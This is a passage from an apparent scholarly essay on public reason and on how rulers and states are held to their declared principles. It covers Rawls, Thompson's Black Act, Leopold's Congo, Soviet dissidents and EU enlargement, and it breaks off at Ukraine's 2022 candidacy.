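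The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* traces the general idea to Hobbes, Kant and Rousseau, but the best-known version is that of the American philosopher John Rawls. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) starts from the fact that free people will always disagree about religion and morality, so no group can expect others to accept laws based only on its own creed. He therefore proposes a criterion of reciprocity, which requires people who propose terms for living together to think it reasonable for others to accept them as free and equal citizens, and not because they are manipulated or in a weaker position. In Rawls's example, the heretic Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but he could not accept the reason.

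This standard is stricter than Elster's. Madison's impartial case for property qualifications for voting would fail it, because Rawls lists such qualifications with slavery and religious persecution as things that no reason meeting the criterion could justify.

The standard, however, applies only to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and to what judges, officials and candidates say about them in their public roles, with judges under the strictest demands. Churches, universities, newspapers and private citizens talking among themselves may argue as they like. Officials who explain their positions in terms of public reason fulfill what Rawls calls the duty of civility. Ordinary citizens fulfill it by voting as if they were legislators and by repudiating officials who violate public reason. Rawls insists that the duty is moral and not legal, because a legal duty would violate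 freedom of speech, so any penalty has to come from the voters.

*John Rawls on public reason* (Weithman, 2009) describes how Rawls later relaxed the duty. At first, citizens had to be able to explain how political values supported the policies they favored. Rawls then added "the proviso", which lets people bring their religious or philosophical doctrines into political debate at any time, provided they give proper political reasons "in due course". He left open who had to give these reasons and how soon. He thought the abolitionists and the civil rights movement had met the condition, despite their religious language, because their doctrines supported basic constitutional values.

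### Whether the speaker has to mean it

Rawls requires sincerity but not purity of motive. We use political power properly, he writes, only when we sincerely believe that the reasons we would give for using it are sufficient. A legislator who hates slavery because of the Gospel but argues against it in terms of equal liberty is not a hypocrite if she thinks equal liberty is enough to settle the question. On the hospital ward, the self-deceived manager, who has come to believe in her rule about Christmas, would meet this standard, and the cynical one, who has not, would fail it. Rawls's full ideal is more demanding because it also requires officials to act from public reason.

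Rawls explains why sincerity matters with the example of Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. They tolerated each other only as a truce, and either side would have imposed its faith if it had won. Such people might live under a constitution that protects every religion and discuss politics in neutral language for the sake of peace. He does not count this as stability for the right reasons, because they have no real allegiance to the ideals they appeal to.

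One can also argue that sincerity hardly matters, because people subject to a decision mainly need a reason they can examine. Kant's test applies to the maxim of an action, not the motives behind it, and Lafont requires that the justification be visible to the people bound by the decision. On this view, an insincere official who gives them a good reason has done his duty to them.

Suppose an official must close one of two village schools. He spares the one his sister's children attend, and says that the school with fewer pupils should close. If the enrollment figures are public, parents can check whether he applied his rule correctly. If the school he spared later becomes the smaller one, they can hold him to the rule whatever his motive was, as the nurses could with their manager. But if only he has seen the figures, or if he relies on a private forecast of how many children will live in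 each village in ten years, the parents have to take his word for it, and they have less reason to trust him if he never cared about enrollment.

So an insincere speaker can still serve much of the norms' purpose when listeners can check his reasons for themselves. Rawls's worry is stronger when listeners depend on the speaker's honesty about the facts, and stronger still when they want to know how he will behave after the balance of power shifts. The official will apply his rule against his sister's school only if somebody is in a position to complain.

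### Good reasons for opposite policies

Critics object that a norm which both sides of a dispute can satisfy does not restrain either side. Rawls himself supplies a good example. In 1784 and 1785, Patrick Henry and James Madison debated whether Virginia should have an established church. Henry argued that Christian knowledge improves people's morals and keeps the peace, and that this requires paying for learned teachers. He did not argue that Christianity was true. Madison replied that an orderly society did not need an established church. He pointed to colonies that had prospered without one, notably Pennsylvania, and to the corruption of past establishments. Rawls thinks both men argued almost entirely from political values.

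His remarks on marriage are more awkward for him. He holds that a government that defends monogamy or opposes same-sex marriage for its own sake is relying on a religious or moral doctrine that others need not share. But he allows that the argument against same-sex marriage would be proper if such marriages harmed the raising of children. Someone whose objection is purely religious can therefore restate it in terms of public reason by adding a claim about children. Elster would call the restated objection an impartial equivalent.

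Rawls answers that public reason concerns the kind of reasons people give and does not favor particular policies. He expects reasonable citizens to disagree about abortion, for example, because they rank the same political values differently. He says they should vote sincerely and treat the result as legitimate. Catholics who lose the vote may keep arguing against a right to abortion, but may not resist it by force. He says that judges who find the legal arguments evenly balanced must likewise decide on legal grounds, not on their own politics. This argument may be a good defense of the resulting law, but it does not show that anyone has had to concede anything.

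The Virginia debate suggests a better reply. Henry argued that public order depended on state support for Christian teaching, which made Pennsylvania's prosperity relevant to his case. It would have had no bearing if he had argued from revelation. In the same way, a person who opposes same-sex marriage for the sake of children has made a claim that studies of children can refute, and if they do, he needs another reason. Stating a demand in public terms can thus weaken the speaker's position even when the demand stays the same. How much it does so depends on how easily listeners can check the claim. Virginians could look at a nearby colony, but few voters can judge a theory about how tax cuts affect growth.

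### Conflicts that talk of the common good conceals

Speakers who are allowed to mention only the common good may leave out things other participants need to know. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* that people sometimes have legitimately conflicting material interests, which cannot always be merged into a larger common good without distortion.

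If a city wants to flood a valley to make a reservoir, it can easily argue in general terms, since many people need water. The farmers in the valley would object mainly because they would lose their land. If people at the public meeting disapprove of selfish arguments, the farmers may talk about rare birds instead. The city could then agree to build a bird sanctuary without anyone discussing what will happen to the farmers. The disapproval of selfish arguments doesn't hinder the city, because its own interest already looks like the public's.

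In *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy*, Mansbridge, Bohman and colleagues (2010) would allow self-interest in deliberation as long as considerations of fairness constrain it and participants aim for an absence of coercion, which they recognize is impossible to achieve in practice. They also count some negotiation as deliberation, including integrative negotiation, in which the parties look for a settlement that serves both sides better than splitting the difference. The farmers could then say what they stand to lose and ask for equally good land elsewhere. If disagreement remained, a vote could settle it.

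Rawls has a partial defense. His limits apply only to officials and candidates on fundamental questions, so the farmers would be free to speak. He also grants that interests have to enter the discussion at some point. The objection applies more directly to the norm against selfish arguments that Coleman observed in assemblies.

Elster's speakers make concessions because they have to disguise their interests. Appeals to fairness can have the same effect even when people state their interests openly. A farmer who says that he wants money has given nobody else a reason to pay him. If he says that anyone who loses land to a public project should get land of equal value, he has stated a principle that the next family can use, and one that he would have to follow if he ever sat on the city council. Listeners who know what he stands to gain can also better judge whether the principle suits him too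 well.

### Where the norms have a hold

Even a sincere public justification does not protect people whose standards differ from the audience's. If most people in Geneva agreed with Calvin about heresy, he could have defended the burning of Servetus openly and consistently, and publicity would only have strengthened support for the sentence. Reciprocity is meant to prevent this, but it works only where the audience already regards a heretic as an equal citizen.

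Citizens also have to be willing to act on their judgment. Rawls calls their readiness to repudiate officials who violate public reason one of the roots of democracy. He was not confident that Americans of his day would do this. He wrote that campaign money distorted public discussion, and that even farsighted leaders could not persuade "a misinformed and cynical public" to accept sensible reforms.

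Some rulers can ignore the audience whatever its standards. Rawls says that his theory does not engage people who see politics as a struggle between friend and foe, or as a fight to win the world for the whole truth. A ruler who sincerely accepts public reason may follow it even when nobody could make him. An insincere ruler has reason to follow it only while he needs the agreement of people who share the standards he appeals to and will turn against him if he violates them. If the Catholics or the Protestants had won outright, the losers could still have quoted the winners' earlier words about toleration, but they could not have punished the winners for going back on them.

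## Historical cases of rulers held to their own justifications

Ruling groups have often justified their position by a principle that suited them, and outsiders have then invoked that principle against them, sometimes gaining something by it. The best-documented cases run from eighteenth-century England to the Soviet Union. The gains varied a great deal, and historians can explain each of them in a way that gives the principle only a minor role.

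### Bolingbroke and the Whigs' own principles

The Whigs, who dominated British politics after 1714, justified their rule by the Revolution of 1688, when opponents of James II drove him out in the name of liberty. Whig writers of the 1690s had warned that a king could ruin a free constitution by keeping a standing army in peacetime, or by buying members of Parliament with paid offices and pensions. These doctrines made the party's hold on office respectable, but by the 1720s they were becoming awkward, because the Whig first minister, Sir Robert Walpole, governed with a peacetime army and a large following of members who held government posts.

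Viscount Bolingbroke turned Whig doctrines against Walpole, though he was an unlikely champion of them. As a Tory minister in 1714 he had promoted a law against the schools of Protestant dissenters, and after fleeing to France he served the Stuart claimant to the throne as secretary of state. The government later pardoned him but kept him out of the House of Lords. From 1726 he and his allies attacked Walpole in a newspaper, *The Craftsman*, and returned repeatedly to the army and the corruption of Parliament.

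Historians who thought Bolingbroke believed in his professed principles used them to explain his conduct, while those who thought he only wanted office did not treat them as an explanation. The intellectual historian Quentin Skinner argued in *Augustan Party Politics and Renaissance Constitutional Thought* (2002) that scholars had mostly got the facts right but used the wrong framework to explain them. In his view, both camps assumed that a principle helps explain a politician's conduct only if he believes in it.

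Even if Bolingbroke believed none of it, he had to convince people that he was acting out of patriotism, because many of them regarded organized opposition to the king's ministers as close to disloyalty. He could do that only by attacking policies that they already thought a patriot should attack, which Whig writers had identified a generation earlier. His need to look principled therefore explains why he campaigned against the standing army and paid members of Parliament, and why he kept quiet about the Church and the Stuarts. Skinner argues more generally that someone who adopts a principle as a disguise can afterward do only what he can plausibly describe in its terms.

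The principles hampered Walpole much less than his critic. He kept the army, and his majorities defeated one bill after another against paid members. In 1733 he did withdraw a plan to collect the duties on wine and tobacco through excise officers, after opponents had denounced it as an instrument of arbitrary government. He fell in 1742, after a badly run war with Spain and a disappointing election, and Parliament then passed a modest act that excluded some officeholders from the Commons. The consistency constraint did not stop William Pulteney, who had led the campaign there, from accepting an earldom, but it permanently damaged his reputation.

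Walpole may have retreated over the excise more because merchants feared for their profits and members faced an election the next year than because anyone loved liberty. Bolingbroke may also have been sincere. Most readers have taken him for an enemy of all parties, but according to *Lord Bolingbroke's theory of party and opposition*, he promoted a systematic opposition party in Parliament. If he had a considered theory of opposition, he had less need to disguise his motives. Skinner's argument still holds in that case because it applies to sincere believers too, but this also makes it as hard to test on the historical record as Elster's theory.

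### The Black Act and the rule of law

Walpole was also in power when Parliament passed the Black Act of May 1723, which extended the death penalty to offenses such as stealing deer and cutting down trees. The Act was named for the blackened faces of the men who raided forests and parks. The historian E. P. Thompson, who said he worked in the Marxist tradition, wrote its history in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975).

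The gentry of the time justified their authority by the rule of law, which in theory protected the property and person of every freeborn Englishman equally. The law also served their own interests. Thompson notes in his closing chapter, long extracts of which appear in the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The rhetoric and the rules of a society*, that it kept the royal prerogative away from their estates and held those estates together through entails and marriage settlements. They also used it against their poorer neighbors. People in and around the forests had long grazed animals, gathered wood and cut turf on land that others now claimed outright. According to the legal scholar Cole (2001) in *An Unqualified Human Good*, Parliament turned many of these customary rights into crimes, with "perfunctory compensation" at best. Thompson called the Black Act a bad law made by bad legislators.

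Foresters and small tenants could use the same law. Those who could find "a purse and a lawyer" sued for their rights, and some tenants won by citing sixteenth-century precedents. In the 1790s radical reformers based their case on Locke and Blackstone, authorities that any gentleman would have recognized.

Thompson thought this was bound to happen. Rulers want their subjects to accept the law as just, because they then need less force. But most people have a strong sense of justice where their own interests are concerned, and they will not be taken in "by the first man who puts on a wig". If the law plainly favors one side, it legitimizes nothing. Courts must therefore seem independent of the powerful, and Thompson held that they can do so only by following their own rules, even when this means deciding against the powerful. He concluded that England's rulers were "prisoners of their own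 rhetoric", since they could not break the rules without destroying a system that suited them. Elster later made a similar point, that a justification must not match its author's interests too closely, but Thompson was describing courts over several generations.

Thompson could point to a Richmond publican who escaped a death sentence that the law officers, the first minister and the king had already decided on. He also credited the law with discouraging arbitrary imprisonment, torture and the use of troops against crowds. In his account, when the government faced Thomas Paine's followers and the radical press at the end of the eighteenth century, it "surrendered to the law" rather than rule by force, which would have meant repudiating 150 years of its own constitutional claims. London juries acquitted Thomas Hardy and two other reformers of high treason in 1794, and the government had to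 release them. The foresters did much worse, as enclosure of the common lands continued and Parliament did not repeal most of the Black Act until 1823.

Thompson's fellow Marxists were dismayed when he called the rule of law "an unqualified human good". Adrian Merritt replied that no serious Marxist denied that law had to look fair. On her view, the system keeps the loyalty of the poor by letting them win occasionally, so their victories are evidence that law serves the rulers well. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books also saw "shrewd tokenism" in the authorities' occasional decision to punish one of their own with full severity. The standard example is Earl Ferrers, whom they hanged in 1760 for murdering his steward.

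Merritt agrees with Thompson more than she acknowledges. Both think the powerful conceded something in order to look just, but they disagree about how much. Hanging one earl in a generation did the ruling class almost no harm, while losing a treason trial against organized radicals during a war with revolutionary France did it a good deal more. A government interested only in token concessions would have chosen a less damaging one.

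The American legal historian Morton Horwitz raised a different objection. He argued that rules that restrain power also restrain its benevolent use, and that formally equal procedures favor the shrewd and the wealthy, who know how to work them. This objection also has some force against Elster, because a principle that anyone may invoke helps most those who can afford to invoke it. Thompson concedes as much in his phrase about the purse and the lawyer.

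Bob Fine, whom Cole considers the most thoughtful of the critics, pointed out that elections also limit rulers, and that law adds to their power as well as restricting it. He also disputed some of Thompson's history, arguing that small gentry, farmers and merchants were prominent in the protests and that the hunters may have been claiming absolute property of their own rather than shared rights. If Fine is right, those who held the great landowners to their principles were often people of some property. Cole replies that Thompson knew the protests crossed class lines, and that by the rule of law he meant only that rules apply equally to rulers and ruled and actually limit power. Cole says all three critics accept that this is better than arbitrary rule.

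That is a good defense of the rule of law, but it leaves open whether anyone's need to keep up appearances brought it about. Thompson himself offers a rival explanation, that landowners needed honest courts to protect them from the Crown and from one another. A man whose marriage settlement depended on documents had a selfish reason to want judges who respected them. On this account, the small tenant who won his case benefited from courts that landowners maintained for themselves. Hypocrisy did matter in one respect, because landowners could not openly reserve the courts for their own class.

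### Leopold's pledges in the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium presented his venture in central Africa as an effort to advance science and free trade and to suppress slavery. The powers that met at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 accepted this and recognized a Congo Free State with Leopold, not Belgium, as its sovereign. The General Act they signed required those who governed the region to protect its inhabitants and improve their moral and material well-being, and it prohibited trade monopolies.

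Leopold's pledges won him a territory many times the size of Belgium without a war, and his antislavery reputation helped him get permission in 1890 to levy import duties there. From 1891 his officials claimed the wild rubber and ivory as state property and forced villagers to collect them. Soldiers took hostages, burned villages and killed people who fell short of their quotas. In his *Dispatch of Lord Lansdowne to the signatories of the Berlin Act*, Lansdowne (1903), the British foreign secretary, repeated the allegation that the state cared more about collecting revenue than about governing, and that it relied on forced labor "differing only in name from slavery".

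Much earlier, in 1890, George Washington Williams, a Black American historian, traveled up the Congo River and wrote King Leopold an open letter that accused his government of violating the Berlin Act and appealed to the powers that had signed it. He died the following year, and no government took up his charges. Missionaries sent home reports for years afterward. The introduction to Roger Casement's *Report of the British Consul* attributes the public's long ignorance partly to Leopold's "gift for self-promotion and dissimulation".

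E. D. Morel, a clerk with a Liverpool shipping line, noticed that its ships brought rubber and ivory from the Congo and took back mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the people who gathered the rubber, and he left his job to campaign against the regime. The House of Commons debated the regime on May 20, 1903. According to UK Parliament's *Congo Free State*, a speaker read out the Act's conditions and argued that Britain had a right to insist on them because it was one of the powers that had made them. The House passed its resolution unanimously, as a member recalled a year later in UK Parliament's *Class II*. Lansdowne sent his dispatch in August, while Casement, the British consul, was traveling through the rubber districts. The government published Casement's report in February 1904, and he and Morel soon founded the Congo Reform Association.

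Leopold's officials disputed Casement's evidence. They also denied that the state monopolized trade, arguing that it owned all the land villagers did not actually occupy and was therefore selling its own produce when it sold the rubber that grew there. But a commission of inquiry that Leopold had appointed confirmed much of the criticism in 1905, and in November 1908 Belgium took the colony from him.

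Twenty-three years had passed since the Berlin Act, and about seventeen since the forced collection of rubber began. Some historians estimate that as many as ten million people died from killing, hunger and disease, while others put the number much lower, and nobody took a usable census until the 1920s. The promises did nothing for the great majority of the victims. Even the rescue was mixed, since the Belgian state voted Leopold fifty million francs in gratitude for what it called his sacrifices, and colonial officials kept using compulsory labor in other forms.

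Britain's self-interest is the obvious rival explanation. The Act made one promise to Africans, who had not signed it and could not complain to anyone who had, and another to foreign merchants, whose governments could complain for them. Leopold's system broke both. Liverpool traders he had shut out helped pay for Morel's campaign, and the speaker in the Commons mentioned that the Congo bordered four British possessions. Self-interest doesn't explain everything, because a tariff dispute would hardly have filled public meetings across Britain. *The Three Lives of the Casement Report* describes the movement as one of the first humanitarian campaigns. But the British government might have done very little for the villagers if the merchants had been content.

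The Act gave the campaigners standing. Without it, Leopold could have answered that his treatment of his subjects was his own affair. The Act had less effect across the river in the French Congo, where much of it also applied. France had handed most of that territory to private companies in 1899, and they used methods similar to Leopold's. When the explorer Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza investigated in 1905, the French government declined to publish his findings. Britain, which had just settled its colonial quarrels with France, did not press the matter nearly as hard as it had with Leopold, and France kept its colony.

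### Soviet dissidents and the constitution

Stalin's 1936 constitution guaranteed Soviet citizens freedom of speech, of the press and of assembly. It helped the regime look like an advanced democracy at home and abroad, but it did not protect them from the mass arrests of the next two years. According to the Kirkus review of *To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause*, Stalin's government paid little attention to such guarantees.

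Aleksandr Volpin, a mathematical logician and the son of the poet Sergei Esenin, decided to take Soviet laws literally. Psychiatrists had confined him several times, once for some weeks in 1959. According to *The motive for speaking out*, he read the rules of criminal procedure, which the state had tightened after Khrushchev exposed Stalin's crimes, and saw that officials had not followed them in his case. *The Dictatorship of Reason* (Nathans, 2007) traces his approach more to logic, the philosophy of language and cybernetics than to liberal political theory. He applied it to his private life too, and before his second marriage gave his future wife what amounted to a contract setting out their respective rights and duties.

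Nathans calls the resulting strategy civil obedience in *To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause* (2024), his history of the movement. Volpin wanted people to do only what the law allowed and to insist that officials do the same, whereas civil disobedience means breaking an unjust law. ICWA's *Opposing authoritarianism* quotes Nathans's remark that this called for "its own kind of make-believe", since the dissidents had to pretend that the constitution was the law of the land.

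In September 1965 the KGB arrested two writers, Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel, for publishing satirical fiction abroad. On December 5, Constitution Day, the mathematician Alexander Volpin and others gathered on Pushkin Square in Moscow to demand respect for the constitution and an open trial, as the code of criminal procedure required. The police broke up the gathering within minutes and released most of those they had detained the same evening. The authorities then held a nominally open trial but chose the audience. The court sentenced Sinyavsky to seven years in a labor camp and Daniel to five.

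The method did work in one setting, KGB interrogations. A review of Nathans's book in The Nation (2025) describes how it confused interrogators, who found it hard to charge people with anti-Soviet activity if they asked only that Soviet law be respected. The authorities solved this problem in 1966 by adding articles to the criminal code against spreading slander about the Soviet system and against group actions that disturbed public order. Rulers can amend their own laws when they find them inconvenient, provided nobody can stop them. Officials also sent dissidents to psychiatric hospitals, where the question of whether they had broken a law did not arise.

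In August 1968, eight of Moscow's roughly seven million people went to Red Square to protest against the invasion of Czechoslovakia, according to *In Dissent* in the Jewish Review of Books. Courts sentenced five of them to camps or exile, and doctors confined two others. Psychiatrists had locked Volpin up again that year, and he emigrated in 1972. The dissidents gained another text to quote in 1975, when Soviet leaders signed the Helsinki Final Act, but by the early 1980s the KGB had imprisoned, exiled or driven abroad most of the movement's known members. Mikhail Gorbachev began releasing political prisoners in large numbers in 1987, more than half a century after the constitution had promised free speech.

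The most likely rival explanation is that the dissidents owed what safety they had to a decision by the country's leaders. Stalin's successors had given up mass terror, partly because it had endangered them too. *Sometimes Protest Movements Are a Slow, Slow Burn*, the New York Times review of the book, places the birth of the movement in this milder period. *The motive for speaking out* reports Nathans's view that dissent could start only because the rulers had made a collective choice. The Nation's reviewer adds that the rulers worried about opinion abroad.

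The Soviet constitution guaranteed free speech and assembly in the same words under Stalin in 1937 and Brezhnev in 1965, but only in 1965 could someone quote those guarantees in a public square and be home that night. The difference came from the rulers' fears and policies. Once those had changed, the text may still have mattered, because dissidents could use it to identify the safest demands and interrogators had no ready answer to it.

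### Audience, delay and the cost of refusal

| Case | Who could make refusal costly | Delay | What refusal put at risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walpole's government | Members of Parliament and voters | 7 years to the excise retreat, 16 to his fall | His majority | Excise plan withdrawn, army kept |
| England's landed rulers | Judges, juries and other landowners | Varied by lawsuit; a century to repeal most of the Black Act | Courts on which their own estates depended | Some acquittals and small victories, enclosure continued |
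| Leopold II | Britain, other signatories and the Belgian parliament | 23 years | International recognition of his rule | Loss of the colony, with a payment |
| Soviet leadership | Foreign governments and readers, weakly | 29 years to the first demonstration, 22 more to the mass releases | Reputation abroad | Awkward interrogations, then new laws and repression |

The people whom the principle was supposed to protect could seldom enforce it themselves. Congolese villagers depended on the British Foreign Office and on aggrieved merchants. Soviet dissidents found most of their readers abroad. The London Review of Books' *To the Success of Our Hopeless Cause* reports Nathans's observation that they had no interest in "going to the people" as earlier Russian radicals had done, and their memoirs sold well to American and British book clubs. The small tenants relied on courts that the gentry wanted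 for themselves. Even *The Craftsman*, which ordinary readers enjoyed, could hurt Walpole only through the votes of members of Parliament and the propertied minority who elected them. In practice, quoting a ruler's words is a way to recruit someone stronger, and it tends to fail when no one stronger has a reason to listen.

Much of the delay in the Congo came from distance and concealment. Leopold's pledges were public from the start, but the abuses in the rubber districts were hidden. Belgium took over less than five years after Casement provided evidence that newspapers could print. The Soviet delay had more to do with fear. People in Moscow in 1937 could see that the arrests contradicted the constitution, but they knew they would be punished for saying so.

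The cases in the table also suggest that rulers responded less to threats to their reputation than to threats to something they relied on every day. Walpole could not govern without a majority, and the gentry could not pass on their estates without courts that people believed in. Soviet leaders disliked bad press abroad but tolerated it for two decades. Leopold falls between these cases, because he held the Congo only as long as other governments recognized his claim to it.

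### Missing cases and missing comparisons

Four cases chosen because people remember them are a poor guide to how often appeals to rulers' declared principles succeed. Suppose outsiders make 100 such appeals and succeed 5 times. If historians hear of all the successes but only 10 of the 95 failures, they will know of 15 cases and find a success rate of one in three, when the true rate is one in twenty.

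Failed appeals to rulers' own justifications leave fewer traces. Foresters who could not pay a lawyer left no lawsuit for Thompson to find. Scholars rediscovered Williams's letter largely because later events had proved him right. The historian Edele (2025) notes in *Moscow's rights-defenders* that the Moscow movement's foreign links gave it a profile that most other Soviet dissenters never had, so even among dissidents the record favors those with an audience. Nathans worked on Volpin's papers, then uncatalogued, in the Moscow archive of the Memorial Society, which a Russian court ordered closed in 2021.

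Some successes also go unrecorded. A minister who drops a plan because he can't think how to defend it writes no memorandum saying so. Skinner's argument is about this kind of restraint, which any count of appeals and outcomes would miss. The surviving record may therefore exaggerate how often quoting rulers' justifications back to them works and understate how often rulers hold back before anyone can quote them.

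The harder problem is that nobody can know what would have happened in 1903 without the Berlin Act. Morel might have based his campaign on Christian duty, and Britain might have found another pretext for protecting its traders. Two partial comparisons, between Stalin's and Brezhnev's use of the same constitution and between the two Congos under the same Act, show that the words alone were not enough to restrain a ruler, since the results differed when the ruler or the audience did. Testing whether the words were necessary would require comparing rulers who faced the same audience with the same interests, some of whom had made the promise and some of whom had not.

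## States held to the principles they declared

Because governments sign declarations together and then deal with one another for decades, researchers can follow one promise through several countries, or compare states that signed a treaty with states that did not. These comparisons come closer to a test than the histories of Walpole and Leopold do. The best-studied promise is the one western European governments made, more or less by accident, to the countries behind the Iron Curtain.

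### The promise to eastern Europe

After 1989 the former communist countries of central and eastern Europe asked to join the European Community, which soon became the European Union (EU). In *The Community Trap*, the political scientist Schimmelfennig asks why it agreed. Only three of the Community's twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, pressed for an early commitment. He calls these three the drivers and the other nine the brakemen.

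Member states' positions on enlargement mostly followed their interests. Germany produced 27.4% of the EU's output in 1996 but supplied 41.2% of its exports to the region, while France produced 17.8% and supplied 7.4%. Portugal, Spain and Greece made the same textiles and farm goods as the applicants and would have had to share subsidies with them. The applicants' combined output was equal to only 3% of the EU's, but their farmland was equal to 44% of the EU's. Estimates of the extra cost of admitting them under unchanged policies ranged from a fifth to two-thirds of the Community's budget. Britain had little trade in the region, but its Conservative government probably hoped that enlargement would make the Community looser.

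The applicants had almost nothing to bargain with. They depended on the EU for about 40–65% of their trade, while the EU depended on them for no more than about 5%, so closing their markets would have hurt them far more than it hurt the West. They could hardly threaten to let their countries fall into disorder either, since their own reforming governments would have been the first to suffer. Germany was also poorly placed to threaten its partners, because the region accounted for 9% of German trade and the rest of the EU for more than half.

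The early agreements reflected this weakness. From December 1991 the Community offered the applicants association, a trading relationship without a vote or a share of the subsidies. It opened its market to most of their industrial goods but protected farming, textiles, coal and steel, the sectors where the applicants could compete. Portugal blocked concessions on textiles, France on beef and Spain on steel. The agreements mentioned membership only as the applicants' goal.

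A theory that considers only interests and power predicts this outcome and predicts that it would last, but it ended after about eighteen months. In June 1993 the Community's leaders, meeting in Copenhagen, declared that the associated countries would become members once they met certain conditions, which included stable democracy and a working market economy. In March 1998 the EU opened negotiations with five of them. The balance of trade and power had not shifted in the applicants' favor in the meantime.

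Schimmelfennig argues that the supporters of enlargement, who had no threats to make, appealed to the Community's own principles instead. He calls this rhetorical action, the strategic use of arguments based on shared norms. He takes from Elster the idea that speakers who want to be believed must seem impartial and consistent. The opponents of enlargement ended up in rhetorical entrapment, in which they had to accept an outcome they did not want because refusing would have contradicted principles they had declared.

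The treaty that founded the European Economic Community, which took effect in 1958, invited the other peoples of Europe to join and allowed any European state to apply. For thirty years western leaders repeated these principles without having to consider admitting any country under Soviet control, since none was free to apply. They did so again in December 1989, when they named overcoming the divisions of Europe as their objective. By then Poland and Hungary had governments that could ask them to act on what they had said.

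Hungary's foreign minister pointed out that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons despite their economic problems. Margaret Thatcher said that it could not call the eastern countries part of Europe and then treat itself as too exclusive a club to let them in. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, complained in 1991 of speeches made "with a sob in your voice on Sunday" by people who opposed trade concessions on Monday. The German foreign minister denied that national interest played a part. Elster would recognize most of these arguments as impartial equivalents, since Britain and Germany each stood to gain from what they recommended on principle.

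Opponents of enlargement had few respectable replies. Rejecting the principle meant disowning the basis of their own membership. Nobody could plausibly call Václav Havel or Lech Wałęsa a false democrat. The applicants were clearly not ready to join, but supporters were asking only for a promise to admit them later. Opponents did have one good argument, that a larger Community would be harder to integrate more deeply. This embarrassed Britain, which wanted enlargement to have that effect, but not Germany or the Commission, which wanted a Community that was both larger and more closely integrated.

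The drivers also asked for one small step at a time, and each concession made the next refusal look worse. In 1991 France was still blocking any official commitment by the Community, but it declared its support for the membership hopes of Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland in separate treaties with each. Hungary's prime minister promptly announced that he trusted the French president's word. Commission officials, without authority, inserted a sentence favorable to membership into the draft association agreements, and no government formally objected.

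In 1997 Denmark, Sweden and Italy used the same technique. The Commission wanted to begin talks with the central European applicants and Estonia, but the three states favored other applicants. They argued that the EU should open talks with all ten to avoid drawing a new line across Europe. The EU formally opened the accession process for all ten, although it began concrete negotiations with only five.

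### How strong the evidence for entrapment is

Schimmelfennig concedes that he has no direct evidence that the governments acted out of fear for their credibility. In his account, entrapment silences opponents without persuading them, so its main symptom is silence. This fits the Copenhagen decision, which the member states hardly discussed beforehand. The closest thing to testimony comes from Hubert Védrine, an adviser to François Mitterrand, who wrote in his memoirs that the French president felt morally awkward while he was holding out.

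Governments can keep quiet for other reasons. The promise of membership in 1993 set no date and committed them to very little, and each government could still veto the final treaties. The reluctant governments also recovered some of their losses in the terms of entry. When eight of the eastern countries joined in 2004, their farmers started on a quarter of the direct payments that western farmers received, and the older members could restrict workers from the new ones for up to seven years. So the declared principle may have settled whether these countries would join, but it had much less effect on the terms.

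Voters played little part in this. Public support for enlargement was low, and no government risked losing an election by opposing it. Ministers were addressing the other governments and the Commission, whom they would face again at the next meeting. Elster's theory depends on an audience that can punish a speaker for breaking a principle, and here that audience was the speaker's own colleagues, whose trust he needed on every other subject.

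### Turkey and the vetoes

Turkey could quote similar declarations. Its 1963 association agreement treated it as a European country that might one day join. The EU named Turkey a candidate in 1999, and in 2002 the EU promised to open negotiations "without delay" if Turkey met the democratic conditions by December 2004. Turkey then abolished the death penalty, widened political freedoms and granted its Kurdish minority some cultural rights. The Commission judged that Turkey had done enough, and negotiations opened in 2005.

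Some scholars count the opening of EU membership talks with Turkey as entrapment in a very unlikely case, since opponents of Turkish membership had cultural and economic objections but could not use them to stop the talks. Others regard it as a failure because of the terms. The EU said the talks had no guaranteed result, and it allowed for permanent limits on the movement of Turkish workers and on farm and regional funds. Turkish politicians had campaigned against both terms, quoting the EU's own rules. Angela Merkel, then leader of the German opposition, wanted to offer a "privileged partnership" instead of membership, and 76% of Austrians opposed holding talks.

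Both readings can be right. In 2002 the EU promised negotiations, and it held them, but it never said they would end in membership on the usual terms. Because the promise was precise, it was easy to hold opponents to negotiations, but the opponents also knew exactly where their obligation ended.

Turkey later gave opponents of its accession a better excuse. Negotiations have been at a standstill since 2018, and The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* reports the Commission's finding that legal action against elected officials, opposition figures and civil society has intensified. A government that jails its opponents cannot shame others by citing democracy, and those who objected to Turkey because of its size or religion can now cite its democratic record instead.

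*Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024), a debate among six political scientists, includes a broader test. One of them, Ulrich Sedelmeier, examined eleven vetoes against countries trying to join the EU or NATO. If Schimmelfennig is right, a government should veto an applicant only when it can give a reason based on shared norms, unless it has itself moved away from those norms. Three of the vetoes fit this prediction, four contradict it and four are unclear. Hungary and Turkey's obstruction of Sweden's entry into NATO fits, because by then neither government cared much about its standing as a liberal democracy.

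North Macedonia is the most awkward case for the theory. Greece blocked its EU accession for about a decade in a dispute over the name Macedonia. After the country changed its name, France vetoed the start of negotiations, and then Bulgaria did too, making demands about history, language and the Bulgarian minority. Sedelmeier found no good justification in shared norms for any of these vetoes. He thought Bulgaria's weak democratic record might explain why the theory failed there, but that explanation does not apply to Greece or France.

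In reply, Schimmelfennig says that formal vetoes are rare and that governments usually express their opposition earlier and informally. Counting those episodes would add some failures, such as the EU's long refusal to offer Ukraine any prospect of membership, but also many refusals that the applicants' poor democratic records would justify. He also accepts that things changed after 2005, when French voters rejected the proposed European constitution and enlargement became an election issue. In the 1990s governments had been embarrassed in front of each other while few people at home paid attention. Once voters who disliked enlargement were paying attention, ministers became harder to shame in Brussels and the old promises became easier to break.

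### Ukraine after 2022

Ukraine applied to join the EU five days after Russia's full-scale invasion. The EU had long refused to consider Ukrainian membership, and the Netherlands had ratified Ukraine's association agreement only after all the member states confirmed that the agreement implied no right to join. Yet Ukraine became a candidate in June 2022.

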